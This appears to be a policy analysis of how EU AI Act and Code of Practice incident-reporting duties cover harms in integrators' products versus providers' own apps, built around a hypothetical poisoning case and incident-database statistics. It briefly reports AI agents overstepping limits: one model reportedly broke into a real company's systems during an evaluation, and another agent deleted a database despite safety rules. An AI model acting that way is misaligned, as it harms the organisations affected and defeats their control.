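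## What the EU Code of Practice requires for each channel

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the model's provider to report the poisoning even if the shop says nothing. The Act doesn't specify how a provider should find out about such harm, and its only deadline is "without undue delay". The Code of Practice supplies most of the detail.

Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic-risk models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign has the same duty under Article 55 but must show in some other way that it complies.

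### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to carry out "appropriate" post-market monitoring. They must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and about what its surroundings allow it to do, such as which tools it can use. If a signatory provides or deploys AI systems built on its own model, it must monitor the model's behaviour in those systems. This requirement clearly covers ChatGPT and Claude Code, but no matching sentence covers systems that integrators build.

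Signatories also have to "take into account" eleven example methods, which leaves them free to decide against any particular one. Several of the eleven could reach the shop's bot:

| Example method | How it could reveal the poisoning | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and incident forms | The woman or the shop writes to the provider | She doesn't know which model the bot uses, and the shop has reasons to keep quiet |
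| Watching public forums and social media | She posts about the bot | Her post names only the shop |
| Regular talks with affected groups | A consumer organisation raises the case | It may not know whose model was involved |
| Research with academics and civil society | Researchers test shopping bots and find the bad advice | They find a hazard, not her injury |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | The provider finds the answer in its API records | The records don't show the injury, and another company may hold the text |
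| Collecting information on breaches of the provider's rules | An investigation of the shop turns up the chat | The shop broke no rule |

The same measure requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could find that a model gives dangerous advice about household chemicals. But they test the model, so they wouldn't find a mistake caused by the shop's faulty product sheet.

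Measure 3.5 also has a narrower purpose than the reporting duty. Its monitoring is meant to help a provider judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable. The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for others too, but a single bathroom poisoning caused by bad cleaning advice is unlikely to be among them. A provider could therefore satisfy Measure 3.5 with monitoring that never searches for such advice. It would still have to report the poisoning if it learned of it and the injury was serious.

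### Finding incidents and reporting them

Commitment 9 of the chapter covers serious incidents. Signatories have to consider the methods in Measure 3.5 again, and under Measure 9.1 they must also review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A signatory that missed a widely reported failure like Kumma's would have trouble explaining why. This review works best when the coverage names the model, but stories about integrators' products often don't name it.

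Measure 9.1 also requires signatories to make reporting easier for integrators, users and other third parties by telling them about direct channels for reporting to the provider or the authorities, "if available". A paragraph in the API documentation might be enough for integrators. The measure doesn't require the provider to make incident reporting a condition of its contracts, nor does it require the shop to forward complaints or tell customers which model it uses.

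The deadlines for the first report depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

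The second row goes beyond the Act, whose definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. In every row, the deadline runs from when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm is enough to trigger the provider's duty to report.

The first report has to cover seven points:

1. when the incident started and ended;
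2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material showing the model's part in it;
6. the provider's response;
7. anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The provider has to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

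The channels differ most in the root-cause analysis, since the provider may not have the inputs and outputs from the shop's bot. The Code requires information only to the best of the signatory's knowledge, and the signatory must record what it doesn't yet have. A report on the shop's bot could therefore comply with the Code without establishing whether the model made up the advice or copied it from the product sheet.

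According to one of the chapter's recitals, the reason to track information in advance is that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before the provider hears of it. But Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep only the incident documentation they have gathered under Commitment 9, for at least five years. It doesn't require a provider to keep ordinary API traffic for longer than 30 days in case an incident is discovered later.

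### One injury, two deadlines

Suppose the woman spends a week in hospital, so the harm is serious. Both versions of her case start on the day she mixes the chemicals. The provider normally deletes API text after 30 days. The delays are made up but not unusual.

| Day | Provider's chat app | Shop's bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She is poisoned | She is poisoned |
| 3 | Her sister writes to the provider, which finds the chat; the 15 days start | Her sister writes to the shop, which refunds the descaler |
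| 18 | First report is due | – |
| 30 | – | The provider deletes the exchange |
| 42 | – | A solicitor's letter reaches the shop |
| 50 | – | The shop's software supplier works out which model answered |
| 70 | – | The supplier tells the provider; the 15 days start |
| 85 | – | First report is due |

The provider meets its deadline in both columns, although the second report arrives 67 days later and is based on less evidence. If the woman had accepted the refund and never hired a solicitor, the provider would probably never have become aware of the incident, so it would not have filed a report or missed a deadline.

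Starting the deadline on the day of the injury would be unfair, because the provider would often miss it before it could know that anything had happened. But starting it when the provider becomes aware gives providers a reason to avoid finding out. A provider that builds a good reporting channel for integrators has more deadlines to meet than one that hears little. Only the duties to monitor and to read outside sources counteract this, so it matters how far those duties extend to integrators' products.

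It can also be unclear when a provider becomes aware of an incident. That might be when a support agent opens the sister's email, or only when someone senior connects the email with the chat. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems explains this for providers of those systems. The guidance excludes the Article 55 duty, so model providers can use its reasoning as a guide but can't rely on it.

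### How much the Code expects

The missing sentence in Measure 3.5 can be read in two ways. The first is that the drafters knew providers can't see much of what happens in integrators' products and chose not to demand it, so they wrote an explicit rule only for a signatory's own systems. Measure 10.1 supports this reading because it requires signatories to document in detail how their model is built into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A provider that doesn't know how the shop's bot works can leave it out. One recital also says that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models, and not to AI systems.

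The second reading relies on the rest of the chapter. Its recitals stress cooperation with integrators, which may involve agreements to share information. They also call for systemic risk assessments to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may build the model, and for the rules to be interpreted in light of their purpose. Monitoring that ignored integrators' products could miss a systemic risk, because much of a model's use may be in those products. The glossary defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors".

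The glossary also supports the second reading, though less directly. Measure 3.5 requires signatories' monitoring to "include" their own systems, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum that points to further items. On that definition, first-party products are the minimum to monitor, and the lack of a sentence about integrators doesn't exempt them.

The second reading is more convincing on whether providers have to monitor integrators' products at all. A signatory that monitored its own chat app but not its API would struggle to call its monitoring "appropriate". The first reading is more convincing on how much they have to do, because no measure requires safety identifiers, contracts that oblige integrators to report, or access to integrators' complaints. A provider that runs filters on its API, publishes a reporting form and searches the news would probably comply,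 even if it never learned of any of the forty bleach cases in shops.

The recital ties purposive interpretation to assessing and mitigating *systemic* risk, so purposive interpretation is a better argument for finding cyberattacks that criminals run through the API than for finding individual accidents.

### When integrators have to report for themselves

If an integrator's product counts as high-risk under the AI Act, Article 73 gives the integrator a reporting duty. Its deadline is stricter than the Code's. As reproduced in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the ordinary limit is 15 days after the system's provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The 15 days can start before anyone knows which model was involved. If the shop's bot were high-risk, they could start on day 3, when the shop heard from the sister,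 and end on day 18, the same day as for the chat app.

Draft guidance from September 2025 would also require organisations that use a high-risk system to report serious incidents to its provider immediately, which means within 24 hours according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Code sets no deadline for an integrator to report anything to a model's provider.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. It didn't postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that weren't postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. The postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products,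 such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 73 formally applies already, but it probably has little effect before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a regulator could argue that a system that plainly belongs to a listed category is covered now. The Omnibus also exempts operators of many systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless the design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

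Many integrators' products, including the shop's bot, will fall outside Article 73 even after these dates. The electricity supplier's agent is a harder case, since the Act treats safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component", and according to one of its recitals, software meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation has no safety function. The company that sold the agent could argue that it built a tool for handling unpaid bills. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people's health, and a wrongly disconnected breathing machine is a strong argument that the agent is one.

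The Omnibus also changed where reports go. When one company or corporate group develops both the model and a high-risk system built on it, the system's provider now generally reports serious incidents to the AI Office. An integrator with a high-risk system normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission, so the AI Office should still hear about integrators' incidents, but only after a national authority has handled them. If the integrator's report doesn't name the model, the AI Office can't easily connect it with reports about the same model from other countries.

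### The template, and what the public can see

According to Digital Policy Alert, the reporting template the Commission published for model providers in November 2025 closely follows Commitment 9. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the template by the law firm act legal, lists the same nine items as Measure 9.2. It also says one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests the template lacks one.

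Two other details are missing from the nine items. One is the date on which the provider learned of its model's involvement, although the deadline depends on it. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, has fields for when someone detected the incident and when the manufacturer realised that it was reportable. With those dates for the shop's bot, the AI Office could see that 70 days passed before the provider heard anything. If it collected them for every incident, it could compare the delays in different channels.

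The required items also don't include the channel, that is, whether the harm happened in the provider's own product, through its API or through a cloud company. A careful account of the chain of events would mention that the woman was using a shop's bot, but an official who wanted to compare channels would have to read the reports one by one. Counting reports could also mislead, because Measure 9.3 lets a provider include several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. Forty poisonings through a chat app might become a single report, while forty through shops' bots might be reported separately over a year, if at all.

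The public sees even less. The European Commission's page on the Code contains no incident reports and no count of them, though the Commission has confirmed some facts about individual cases, such as OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish their incident reports. Its measure on public transparency covers summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on each model, and the AI Office must follow the Act's confidentiality rules when handling what signatories send it. There are good reasons not to publish incident reports, which may describe a victim's health or an unfixed security hole, but yearly totals by type of harm and by channel would reveal neither.

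### What developers have published about downstream products

What counts as "appropriate" under the Code depends partly on best practice, which the Code defines as what providers of systemic-risk models themselves accept, so what they already do about integrators' products can affect what it requires. Sidhu and colleagues checked whether the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, covered "downstream attribution". The term broadly means tracing outputs or problems in other companies' products back to the model. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's frameworks explicitly covered it.

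In May 2025, Microsoft released Azure AI Foundry Observability, a tool customers can use to monitor and evaluate their own AI applications and agents while they are running. It could help a shop notice that its bot had begun to give strange answers. But it is meant to inform the integrator, and Sidhu and colleagues don't describe any way for it to report an injury to the model's developer.

NVIDIA's framework describes watermarks, signals that its models embed in their outputs so that people or scanning software can later tell where a text or an image came from. A watermark doesn't send anyone a report, but if the woman had saved the bot's answer, it might identify the model even if the shop had forgotten which one it used. Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, though, and may not survive if the shop's software rewrites the answer.

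The survey probably understates what developers do, because it covers only their published frameworks. For example, it records no mention of downstream attribution for OpenAI or Anthropic, but OpenAI's safety identifiers and Anthropic's user profiles help trace requests from integrators' products. These tools would help with a complaint only after it had reached the provider.

Reporting channels were more common. Six of the eleven frameworks explicitly described one, while the other five, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, didn't mention any, though these companies may have such channels elsewhere. Because practice is so uneven, a regulator would struggle to argue that tracing harm through integrators' products is already an accepted standard.

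### Better reporting channels

Researchers have proposed reporting systems that depend less on what providers can see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to set out the main choices in designing such a system, including who reports and to whom, which events count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens afterwards.

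Those choices determine which incidents integrators would report. A compulsory rule for grave injuries would capture cases where a shop knows its bot put someone in hospital but would rather settle quietly. It would do little in cases where the shop refunds the descaler without asking questions. A voluntary, confidential channel is better suited to near misses, such as a customer who read the bot's advice, doubted it and put the bottle away. It would work best if the organisation receiving the reports couldn't punish the shop and didn't pass its name to the provider, which could cut off the shop's access to the model. But the provider might need that name to find the exchange.

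*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Gailmard, Spence and Ho, 2025) recommends that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, much as medicines regulators collect reports of side effects. If doctors and patients could submit reports too, their reports could reach officials without going through the integrator. The doctor who treated the woman could report that she had chlorine poisoning after following advice from a shop's bot, without knowing anything about the model. Once several hospitals had sent in similar reports about different shops, officials could ask each shop which model it used, which would reveal the pattern across the forty shops. The system would work much less well for harms that don't send anyone to a doctor, such as an agent deleting a company's files.

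According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase go further, arguing for mandatory reporting of every incident regardless of severity, including near misses, along with voluntary reports from the public, journalists and researchers. Applying this rule to integrators would produce the fullest record but also the most paperwork. A retailer can't investigate every odd answer from its bot, and officials who received thousands of trivial reports might overlook a serious one, such as the report about bleach.

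Sidhu and colleagues propose a practical way to reduce that burden. In the first report, reporters would give only the information they can reasonably supply, and could mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body would give the report a number so that later reports could add to it. The shop could file on day 3 with the model marked "unknown", and its software supplier could add the name on day 50. If the authority then told the provider straight away, the provider's 15 days would start on day 50 instead of day 70. The supplier would have to name the model within the first 30 days for the provider to have any chance of finding the text before deleting it. This would be easy if the shop's software had recorded the model and the ID of each API call from the start.

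## Whether the incident record leans toward first-party products

The incident record leans toward first-party products if their share of recorded incidents is larger than their share of use. For example, if a provider's own products accounted for eight of every ten recorded incidents involving its models, and also for eight of every ten uses, the record would not lean toward them.

The two channels can be compared by dividing the number of recorded incidents per unit of use in first-party products by the same rate in integrators' products. If first-party products had 80 incidents, integrators' products had 20, and both were used equally, the result would be 4. A result above 1 means that first-party products have more recorded incidents for the same amount of use.

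A value of 4, though, could mean that first-party products do four times as much harm per use, that harm in them is four times as likely to enter the record, or that the harm per use and the chance of its being recorded are each twice as high. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about incident counts in general in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, since those counts depend on the rate of harm, the amount of use and the chance that somebody reports the harm.

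### Counting by developer and deployer

The AI Incident Database lists a developer and a deployer for each incident where possible. Its editors define the developer as whoever produced all or part of the AI system, and the deployer as whoever is responsible for the system in use. One could count an incident as first-party if OpenAI has both roles, and as an integration if OpenAI is only the developer.

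*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted the whole database in roughly this way. Of the 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, almost 45% had the same developer and deployer. But the database covers every kind of AI, and that 45% includes 41 Tesla crashes, so the figure is weak evidence about frontier models.

The method also fails on individual entries. The AI Incident Database has a page on OpenAI that lists incidents by role, starting with those that have the most press reports attached. These were the top four for each role on 12 August 2026, sorted by hand according to the product involved:

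| Incident | OpenAI's role in the database | Product involved | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Florida State University | Developer and deployer | ChatGPT | First-party |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Developer and deployer | ChatGPT | First-party |
| Criminals writing malware | Developer and deployer | ChatGPT | First-party |
| Voice resembling Scarlett Johansson's | Developer and deployer | OpenAI's voice assistant | First-party |
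| Lawyers citing invented court cases | Developer | ChatGPT | First-party |
| North Korean workers using false identities | Developer | Various AI tools | Unclear |
| John Mark Dougan's fake news sites | Developer | ChatGPT and DALL-E 3, among others | First-party, at least in part |
| Pro-Kremlin network feeding falsehoods to chatbots | Developer | Ten companies' or products' chatbots | Mixed |

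Half of these incidents would count as integrations if classified by the roles alone, but judging by the products, five are clearly first-party, a sixth is at least partly first-party, and none can be tied to a particular integrator. The sample is too small to estimate shares. The number of press reports is a poor guide to an incident's importance, because it depends on how long one of the database's volunteers or editors kept searching for articles.

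The method fails here mainly because the database often lists a product's users as its deployers. In the court case, it lists the two lawyers who relied on ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page, as it stood on 30 November 2026, lists students, minors and ChatGPT users as deployers in the case of an Argentine teenager who reportedly consulted ChatGPT while planning a school shooting. Under the EU AI Act, someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer.

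Some errors run in the other direction. The database lists Snapchat as both developer and deployer of its My AI chatbot, and lists Opera and Latitude the same way for Opera's GPT-based assistant and Latitude's game built on GPT-3. A search of the whole database for matching developers and deployers would count all three products as first-party, although each ran on another company's model. The database also lists ChatGPT itself among the deployers of a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a Tahoe for $1. In the entry on Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users, OpenAI is listed among the parties harmed, although the chatbot ran on its technology.

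Some incidents involve neither first-party products nor products built on an API. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page includes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a security evaluation. Anthropic and an outside firm were testing the model, so no customer was using it. OpenAI's page similarly includes disputes over training data.

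Google's record is also hard to interpret because the company runs many kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database's *Google* page lists the company as both developer and deployer of its chatbot, Gemini, in a 2024 case about biased outputs, which is plainly first-party. But incident collections also cover Google's other systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of 9,001 incidents from three public databases, includes a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. That incident is unrelated to whether people reach Gemini through Google's app or another company's.

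Totals for the two roles would therefore be misleading for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike. A better count would require someone to read each entry and apply a rule such as this:

1. Leave out evaluations, disputes over training data and systems that don't use the company's general-purpose models.
2. Identify the product that the person was using.
3. Count the incident as first-party if the model's provider ran that product, whoever the database names as deployer.
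4. Count it as an integration if another company ran the product, even if the database names that company as the developer.
5. Put everything else in an "unclassified" group and publish its size.

The count also needs a date, because editors revise old entries. Between August and November 2026 they retitled an incident involving data workers in Kenya and added the workers' employer, Sama, as a deployer.

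Even careful readers will disagree about some cases. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label incidents independently and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on who provided the AI system but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who deployed it. A count of incidents by channel depends on identifying the deployer, which is harder than identifying the provider.

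### Incidents with no known developer

If nobody can name the model behind an incident, the incident can't count toward any provider's total. Such incidents may be common. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's entries, and an older page of the tracker, *Alleged Developers*, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) puts the share at more than a third for incidents since 2023.

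The tracker's current version, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents, but its commentary no longer gives a figure. The earlier figures cover different periods and are too rough to show whether the situation has improved. The tracker also doesn't sort incidents by whether the harm happened in the model provider's own product. It sorts them by severity, cause, legal risk level and type of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

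Many of the unknown cases are scams and fake videos, so they shouldn't all be treated as hidden integrations. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool that made it. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named AI company in 1,706 of 3,828 malicious-use incidents (about 45%). Of the incidents for which Richards and colleagues could identify neither developer nor deployer, 80% involved deepfakes. The deepfakes' makers may have used specialised image or voice software rather than a systemic-risk model.

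The same study has figures for a narrower group, "participants", that are more relevant to the shop's bot. Richards and colleagues use the term for people who encounter AI while doing something else, such as applying for a job or shopping, which would include the woman asking a retailer about descaler. In incidents that harmed participants, the developer was a third party in 25% of cases, and nobody could identify it in another 32%. The sample again covers all kinds of AI, but the result fits the expectation that people often don't know whose technology a shop or employer is using.

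Incident databases can also miss integrations when they list the product's developer but not the model's. If an entry names only Snapchat as the developer of My AI, the developer is "known", but the entry doesn't link the incident to OpenAI. The database did make that link, because OpenAI's role was public. For the shop's bot, an editor would probably enter the shop's name and have no way to find out whose model it used.

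Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to measuring this problem. Their main analysis covers 1,901 incidents they could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. It counts the company that provided or deployed the finished system, but not the supplier of a model inside it. For example, when My AI posted an unintelligible image to its own Snapchat Story in 2023, they attributed the incident to Snap alone. When they added such suppliers as a check, the total rose by only 53, to 1,954.

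An addition of less than 3% is very small, but it is weak evidence about frontier models. The analysis left out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and included many incidents, such as car crashes, that did not involve a general-purpose model. The 53 also don't include supplier links to incidents already in the sample through another company. The result could mean that databases rarely link harm to a model's supplier, or that such harm was rare among the companies studied.

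### Misuse cases

Many cases of misuse become public through threat reports, in which providers describe abuse they have found and stopped. Providers know whether the offenders used a first-party product or the API, but they don't always include this in the reports.

The AI Incident Database's entry on China-linked accounts that targeted US debates about AI policy names ChatGPT, so that case is first-party. The large cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is also first-party, since Booth reports that it used Claude Code. According to the title of another entry, OpenAI reported influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, but the title mentions no product. Pogorelec's account of the attack on roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September 2026, doesn't establish how the attackers reached the model.

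That makes two first-party cases, no API cases, and two that can't be classified from these accounts. If both unclassified cases came through the API, each channel would have two. Providers could settle such questions by adding one line to each case in their threat reports, giving the channel and, for API cases, whether the offender was the API customer or that customer's user. This would reveal little to attackers, who already know how they gained access.

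These four can't represent API misuse in general. The spam program AkiraBot clearly used OpenAI's API, but researchers at SentinelLABS uncovered it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, warns that providers' own disclosures depend on how much they invest in detection, because a company that looks harder finds more violations. The same would apply within one company. If OpenAI assigned twice as many investigators to ChatGPT as to the API, its threat reports might contain more ChatGPT cases even if misuse were equally common in both.

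### What usage studies cover

To complete the test, a researcher also needs to know how much people use each channel. Most published studies of use cover only the provider's own products:

| Study | First-party use included | Integrators' products included |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Clio study (2024) | Claude's chat app, without Team or Enterprise customers | None |
| Pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR (2026) | Chat conversations, with the same exclusions | None |
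| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT adoption (2026) | Consumer plans | None |
| Anthropic's study of coding expertise (2026) | Interactive Claude Code sessions | None |
| Anthropic's Economic Index (2026 editions) | Chat and, in the June edition, Cowork and Claude Code | Requests sent directly to Anthropic's API |
| Anthropic's study of agent autonomy (2026) | Claude Code | 998,481 tool calls from the public API |

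The pilot gave researchers from each of the three institutions about 250,000 conversations. It was an improvement on studies that only the company's staff could conduct, because outside researchers can check a provider's conclusions. But it also left out API customers, so researchers couldn't use it to compare the channels.

There are good reasons to leave those customers out. Business contracts often restrict what a provider may do with the text, and an integrator's end users may not know that the provider has it. But leaving them out means researchers learn most about the people whom providers could already see best. A study of consumer conversations might find hundreds of worrying exchanges about medicines but would miss similar exchanges with a pharmacy's bot.

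The two exceptions at the bottom of the table don't fill the gap either. The Economic Index classifies the work people do with Claude, and its samples are not proportional to the size of each channel. The autonomy study rated the risk of individual actions but has no data on how they turned out. Neither includes use of Claude through a cloud company that handles the requests itself.

### Why measures of use disagree

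OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, which is the best-known figure for first-party use. A matching figure for integrators' products would count the people who use an OpenAI model through another company's website or app, many of whom also use ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety identifiers can't supply this figure, because they are optional and the same person can have a different one with each integrator.

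Revenue and tokens are easier to count across channels, but neither can replace a count of people or conversations. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and providers use them to calculate API bills. Suppose a provider has one chat app and one integrator, which makes a coding tool. In one week, the chat app has 1,000 users, most of whom pay nothing, and the coding tool has 50 programmers whose agents send long requests. The last column shows the test result if the record contained 80 incidents from the chat app and 20 from the coding tool.

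| Measure of use | Chat app | Coding tool | Chat app's share | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 0.2 |
| Conversations or tasks | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Requests | 12,000 | 60,000 | 17% | 20 |
| Tokens | 12 million | 1.2 billion | 1% | 400 |
| Revenue | $250 | $1,200 | 17% | 19 |

With 100 recorded incidents each, the chat app has a fifth as many incidents per person as the coding tool, but 400 times as many per token. Both rates are correct. They differ because a programmer's agent rereads the same files and so processes far more text than someone asking about dinner. Multiplying by an average number of tokens per person wouldn't solve the problem, since that average differs between channels and changes whenever an integrator redesigns its software.

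Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use. Free users bring in no subscription revenue but can still be harmed, and subscribers pay the same whether they ask one question or a thousand. API customers usually pay for what they use, at prices that vary by model, so a price cut could reduce the API's share of revenue even as its use grew.

The right measure depends on the harm. For an agent that deletes files, the number of agent tasks makes sense, because something could go wrong in each task. For dangerous advice, the number of conversations on the relevant subject is better. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing the measure in advance with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the shop's bot, the question might be "Among conversations with retailers'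 bots about cleaning products, how many recommend a dangerous mixture per year?"

A provider might be able to answer this for its own chat app by sampling conversations. For integrators' products, it would first have to find the retailers and then group their requests into conversations, and a cloud company may hold some of the text. Researchers who study other kinds of AI have an easier time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's official records of the miles self-driving cars travel. For deepfakes, it relies on a much rougher measure, the number of stars users have given popular open-source software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

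Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it. They also favour comparing trends over time, because a constant reporting bias largely cancels out. Trend comparison works well for a single channel with stable reporting, but it is less useful for comparing these two channels across 2026, when providers changed how long they keep customers' text and Claude Code's growth changed what Anthropic's API samples contained.

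The public evidence suggests that first-party products account for most of the best-documented incidents involving OpenAI. It doesn't establish a lean under the test, because nobody has published figures in a form that would show whether, or by how much, that share exceeds the products' share of use.

### Why first-party cases might dominate

Four explanations are plausible, and they have different consequences for safety. Two concern what gets into the record, and the other two concern how much harm each channel causes.

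**Weaker detection in integrators' products** has the most support, because it follows from who holds the accounts, conversations and complaints. Companies also rarely report incidents themselves. They had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with securities filings. The record therefore depends mostly on outsiders, who can see when they are using ChatGPT but may have no way to find out which model a shop's chatbot runs on.

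Delay makes this worse. Where Allmendinger and colleagues had both a harm's start date and the date under which a database listed it, the typical gap was 117 days, and a quarter exceeded 485 days. By then, a provider with ordinary 30-day API logs would usually have deleted the evidence. An old conversation is more likely to survive in a user's own chat history, where the user or a relative can take a screenshot.

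First-party visibility can also affect how much harm researchers attribute to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which conversational AI had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate cases. Six entries concerned individuals and three were safety tests, so most of that total must have come from the remaining three, which described many people at once. One of those drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of distress, which OpenAI could make because it could link messages to accounts. A provider whose model reached the same number of people through a hundred small apps could not have published a comparable figure.

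**Consumer chat has more vulnerable users.** People confide in chat apps, and Mengesha and colleagues note that consumers have turned to general-purpose chatbots as health tools because healthcare organisations have adopted AI relatively cautiously. A programmer is less likely to ask a coding assistant at work about suicide, so some of the difference in recorded deaths probably reflects a real difference in harm.

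This explanation could account for a surplus of self-harm cases in ChatGPT, but not for a surplus of deleted databases in Claude Code. It also works less well for integrations meant for children or lonely people. Users of Snapchat's My AI or FoloToy's bear may be more vulnerable than the average ChatGPT user, and those products run on models from companies that can't see the users' accounts.

**Famous products get more press coverage.** The AI Incident Database relies on news stories, mostly in English, and Richards and colleagues point out that journalists favour surprising or controversial events. Dangerous advice from ChatGPT would be national news, while the same advice from a regional retailer's chatbot might not be reported even locally. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct for this kind of effect by using Google search trends to measure public attention.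 A researcher could apply the same method to channels by checking whether reported ChatGPT incidents rise with searches for ChatGPT even when use is flat.

Incidents in integrators' products can also be wrongly attributed to a famous provider or its product. Press coverage of the Kumma bear linked OpenAI to match-lighting instructions that had come from Mistral's model, and the Chevrolet entry lists ChatGPT as a deployer of the dealer's bot. Such errors raise the famous provider's total without making the integrator's product easier to find. They affect well-known models most, so they could make OpenAI's record look more first-party than Mistral's even if the two companies' models did equal harm in their own products and equal harm in integrators' products.

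Products built on APIs may have fewer recorded incidents because they cause less harm, if the companies that build them generally add safeguards. A shop, for example, can restrict its bot to questions about orders, block risky subjects and have staff check the answers. In Anthropic's study of agents, most actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

This explanation is the hardest to judge from incident records, because a safe product and an unobserved one both produce few reports. The number of safeguards doesn't settle it either. PocketOS's agent had safety rules and deleted the database anyway, and an integrator can just as easily remove protections that the provider's own app would have had. A narrow purpose helps only with harms outside that purpose. For example, a bot that discusses only cleaning products will get questions about bleach in a larger share of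 its conversations than ChatGPT does.

Testing could separate this explanation from the first. Researchers could put the same 200 questions about household chemicals to a provider's chat app and to forty shops' bots known to use the same model, then have a chemist mark the answers without knowing where they came from. The test wouldn't rely on injuries or reports, so differences in detection wouldn't affect the result. If the bots gave as many dangerous answers as the app but still had far fewer recorded incidents per conversation, safer answers could not explain the gap. The researchers would still need to check whether shoppers were less likely to follow the advice.

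## What a skewed record does to risk estimates

Providers have to estimate their models' risks without waiting for a test like that. The Code of Practice requires these estimates to take known incidents into account, so gaps in the incident record can carry over into the estimates.

### Where incidents enter the Code's risk assessment

Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using what they have learned from serious incidents, model tests and other research. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and an amount of damage in euros, or just a word such as "moderate". A signatory can therefore call a harm unlikely without saying how many incidents it thinks it has missed.

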